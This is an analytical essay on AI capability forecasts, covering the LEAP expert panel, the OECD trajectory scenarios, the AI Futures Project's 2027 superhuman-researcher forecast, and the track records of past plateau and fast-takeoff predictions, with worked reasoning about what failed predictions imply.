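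The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the same large group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes a round held in August and September 2025 with 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

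The panel's best-known result concerns slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

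These percentages are experts' predictions of how the panel will judge AI progress, so they are not quite probabilities of each scenario. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) quotes the question, which asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the figures as plain probabilities. It then agreed to correct them, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

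A later round, from April and May 2026, covered AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median forecasts are a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% chance of agreement gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

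The remaining 20% is the closest any of these surveys comes to a probability for a low ceiling. A system that beats most professionals at computer security and AI research would surely be past the danger threshold D, so AGI can't arrive this century unless AI passes D. The median expert's answer therefore implies at most about a 20% chance that AI stays below D this century. The chance should be lower than that, since AI could pass D long before it masters every occupation. But the 20% sets no limit on the chance that *language models* stay below D, because some other kind of AI might be what passes it.

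Forecasts of AGI have moved earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a 2022 survey in which the median forecast from 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2026, superforecasters' median answers to LEAP imply about a 40% chance by 2047, although the two surveys defined AGI differently.

### How the panel's forecasts have done

Two of the panel's forecasts already look too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gives a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous maths problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, about 14 months after the survey. If the experts had spread their 60% evenly over the years to 2040, they would have given about a 5% chance of this happening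 so soon.

The panel also forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours.

Experts predicted that models would reach an 8-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2028. A horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes would grow to 8 hours in under ten months even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may not have followed this benchmark closely.

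Experts have also doubted an explosion. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (August 2025) described a study that asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed if AI already outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Even then, the median answer was only 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. METR later estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. This doesn't contradict the forecasts, which were about a threefold speed-up, but it came when AI was still well short of outperforming researchers on such projects.

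### The OECD's four scenarios

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD and declined to give probabilities for any of them. They also interviewed nine experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their questions included what peak level of performance the experts expected AI to reach reliably by 2030, and when, "if ever", AI working with little or no human input would exceed human performance on most relevant capabilities.

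The table shows how long a software task AI could complete half the time in mid-2030 under each scenario.

| Scenario | Assumption | Task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | The horizon doubles once more, then stops growing | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Every doubling takes seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

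A day here means 24 hours of work, so 2 days is more than a normal working week. Most of the nine experts' expectations fell between slowing progress and continued progress. Some also thought a stall was plausible, some thought superintelligence was, and others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. Nine people are too few to show how common any of these opinions is.

AI models had already exceeded the stall scenario on this measure when the paper came out in February 2026. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours that December. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. At the current pace, they would pass the slowing-progress scenario's 2030 figure in about three months.

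Progress could still stall later, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a possible plateau after rapid progress through 2027. But the timing matters a great deal for safety. A plateau at the 2025 level might have left AI below most of the danger thresholds, whereas a plateau now would leave the world with a model that OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity.

The fast scenario's date depends heavily on the assumed rate of acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling is 10% faster than the last, a figure they call relatively arbitrary. At 30%, the scenario would arrive in 2027; at 3%, in 2034; and with no acceleration, in 2037. We can't reliably distinguish between 3% and 10% with existing data, so we can't use this method to determine whether to expect such AI in 2030 or several years later.

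The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats a complete stall as less plausible. Its first key finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase, and it predicts that AI will work more autonomously by 2030.

### The AI Futures Project's date of 2027

The most prominent fast forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said on 10 November 2026 that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. This is close to one of Anthropic's definitions of its danger threshold for AI research. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

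METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was progressing at 1.7 times the historical rate, then used several methods to estimate a date from this and other data.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
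| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming an explosion driven by software | Some time in 2027 |
| Run their own full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

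The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on data from Anthropic, the first is a simplified version of the last, and the fifth assumes the explosion that sceptics dispute. The mid-2028 date also comes from staff estimates, which may be too high.

Lifland and colleagues were open about how badly their own model had done. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, which used their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. The February 2027 date comes from discarding every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate. This leaves only the fastest few per cent, so an early date is to be expected.

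When an event that a model gave a 4% chance is reported to have happened, the mistake could be in the report rather than the model. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. With a 4% prior chance, 1,000 cases would produce 32 correct reports and 96 false alarms, so a report would be right only a quarter of the time. If the prior chance should have been 20%, a report would be right two thirds of the time. Both error rates are invented, but the example shows that the forecast depends on why the model failed. Lifland and colleagues looked into this and reached no strong conclusion.

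The new forecast also fits poorly with the data from OpenAI. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, while Naam found that OpenAI's agents were behind the same scenario by a factor of about 100 on real research tasks. Both could be correct, because the first compares the speed of progress and the second compares the length of tasks AI can do. But a company whose AI fails at many short tasks would probably not dismiss its researchers within a year.

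### Predictions of a plateau

People have been announcing a plateau for years. The table lists some of the best-known occasions.

| Date | Prediction or report | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Marcus publishes the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" | ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 the next March |
| November 2024 | News outlets report that bigger pretraining runs are bringing smaller gains | Reasoning models made large gains with almost no change in pretraining loss |
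| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 disappoints many people | OpenAI released o3 two months later, with a much higher capability score |
| July 2025 | Brookings sees no sign of the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023 | METR's horizons grew faster than before |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 disappoints many people | The longest horizon went from about 2 hours to as many as 27 in 15 months |
| February 2026 | Ge and colleagues fit a sigmoid that had its midpoint in June 2025 | Models had already passed the implied ceiling |

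Some of these people were partly right. Marcus argued mainly that bigger networks alone would not become reliable, and he recommended combining them with symbolic methods. Models still make things up, and later progress depended on more than size. But a reader who took his article's title literally would have expected far less progress over the next four years than there was.

The reports of late 2024 were accurate about pretraining, as OpenAI's loss figures later confirmed, but it was a mistake to infer from them that capability would level off. Brookings nearly avoided this mistake. It noted that companies hoped for gains from letting models reason for longer, but it considered those gains small and limited to fields with clear answers, such as mathematics and programming. The gains did turn out to be largest in those fields, but they were bigger than Brookings expected.

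Brookings also wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. Only fourteen months later, OpenAI announced its automated research intern, a working product that still needs human direction.

GPT-5 was disappointing, but it was probably a poor guide to the limits of the technology. OpenAI may have aimed for a cheap model that millions of people could use instead of the most capable one it could build. Hobbs and colleagues point out that OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, compared with $150 for GPT-4.5, though they acknowledge that prices are imperfect evidence of a model's size.

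### Predictions that came too early

Forecasts of rapid progress also have a poor record, and a longer one. Good's guess of 1978 is an early example. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" (quoted by Brookings), but nobody had them by 2023.

More recent misses are smaller. In August 2025, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt looked back at the arguments for very fast progress that year. If they had been right, models might by then have had a 50% time horizon of 8 hours, but GPT-5's was just over 2 hours. Greenblatt therefore lowered the estimated probability of fully automated AI research from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033.

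Models passed 8 hours by February 2026, so the fast scenario was only about six months early. Greenblatt's new forecast, that time horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years, then turned out too slow. At that rate, they would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to about 15 hours by November 2026. METR's figure had reached 27 hours, although it used a different set of tasks.

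Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 has held up better than the much higher one that soon replaced it. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) gives the 20th-to-80th percentile range around the January median as 15 to 40 hours. METR's November figure falls well within that range.

The AI Futures team has changed the direction of its AGI forecasts more than once. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier at the start of 2026 because of Anthropic's rapid progress. The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) expressed somewhat more confidence, since the model and the evidence had improved, but moved the dates only slightly earlier; the large shift came in November.

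*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next revise their forecasts, so changing direction isn't a fault in itself. But its history of revisions suggests that many forecasters moved together, to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026, as different companies took the lead. When forecasters respond to the same few releases, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the releases themselves.

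### Why failed predictions are weak evidence

The failed plateau announcements in the first table do not show that the next one will be wrong too. If AI levels off in 2030 and somebody announces a plateau every year from 2022, the first eight announcements will be wrong and the ninth will be right. Until 2030, the record will look the same as it would if there were no ceiling.

The failed predictions do rule out early plateaus, which should make us less confident that one is coming within the decade but slightly more confident that one will start next year. Suppose that at the start of 2022 you put the chance of a plateau within ten years at 50%, or 5% for each year. By the end of 2026, five of those years have passed without one. The chance of a plateau by the end of 2031 has fallen from 50% to 33%, because half of the possible dates have gone, but the chance of one in 2027 has risen from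 5% to 6.7%.

The same reasoning applies to the fast-takeoff view. An intelligence explosion would also happen only once, after many premature announcements, so the failed forecasts of 1978 and 2023 are weak evidence about 2027. They do show that clever people can be wrong by decades when they have no measurements to work from.

The reasons behind the failed predictions are more useful than the number of failures. In late 2024 and 2025, observers correctly saw that one source of progress was weakening, but they underestimated what could replace it. Reasoning took over from pretraining, and pretraining improved again in 2026. Anyone who announces a plateau now should show that a current method is running out and explain why no substitute will appear. However, two recoveries are a small sample. Even if each slowdown had a one in five chance of being permanent, AI would recover from two in a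 row 64% of the time.
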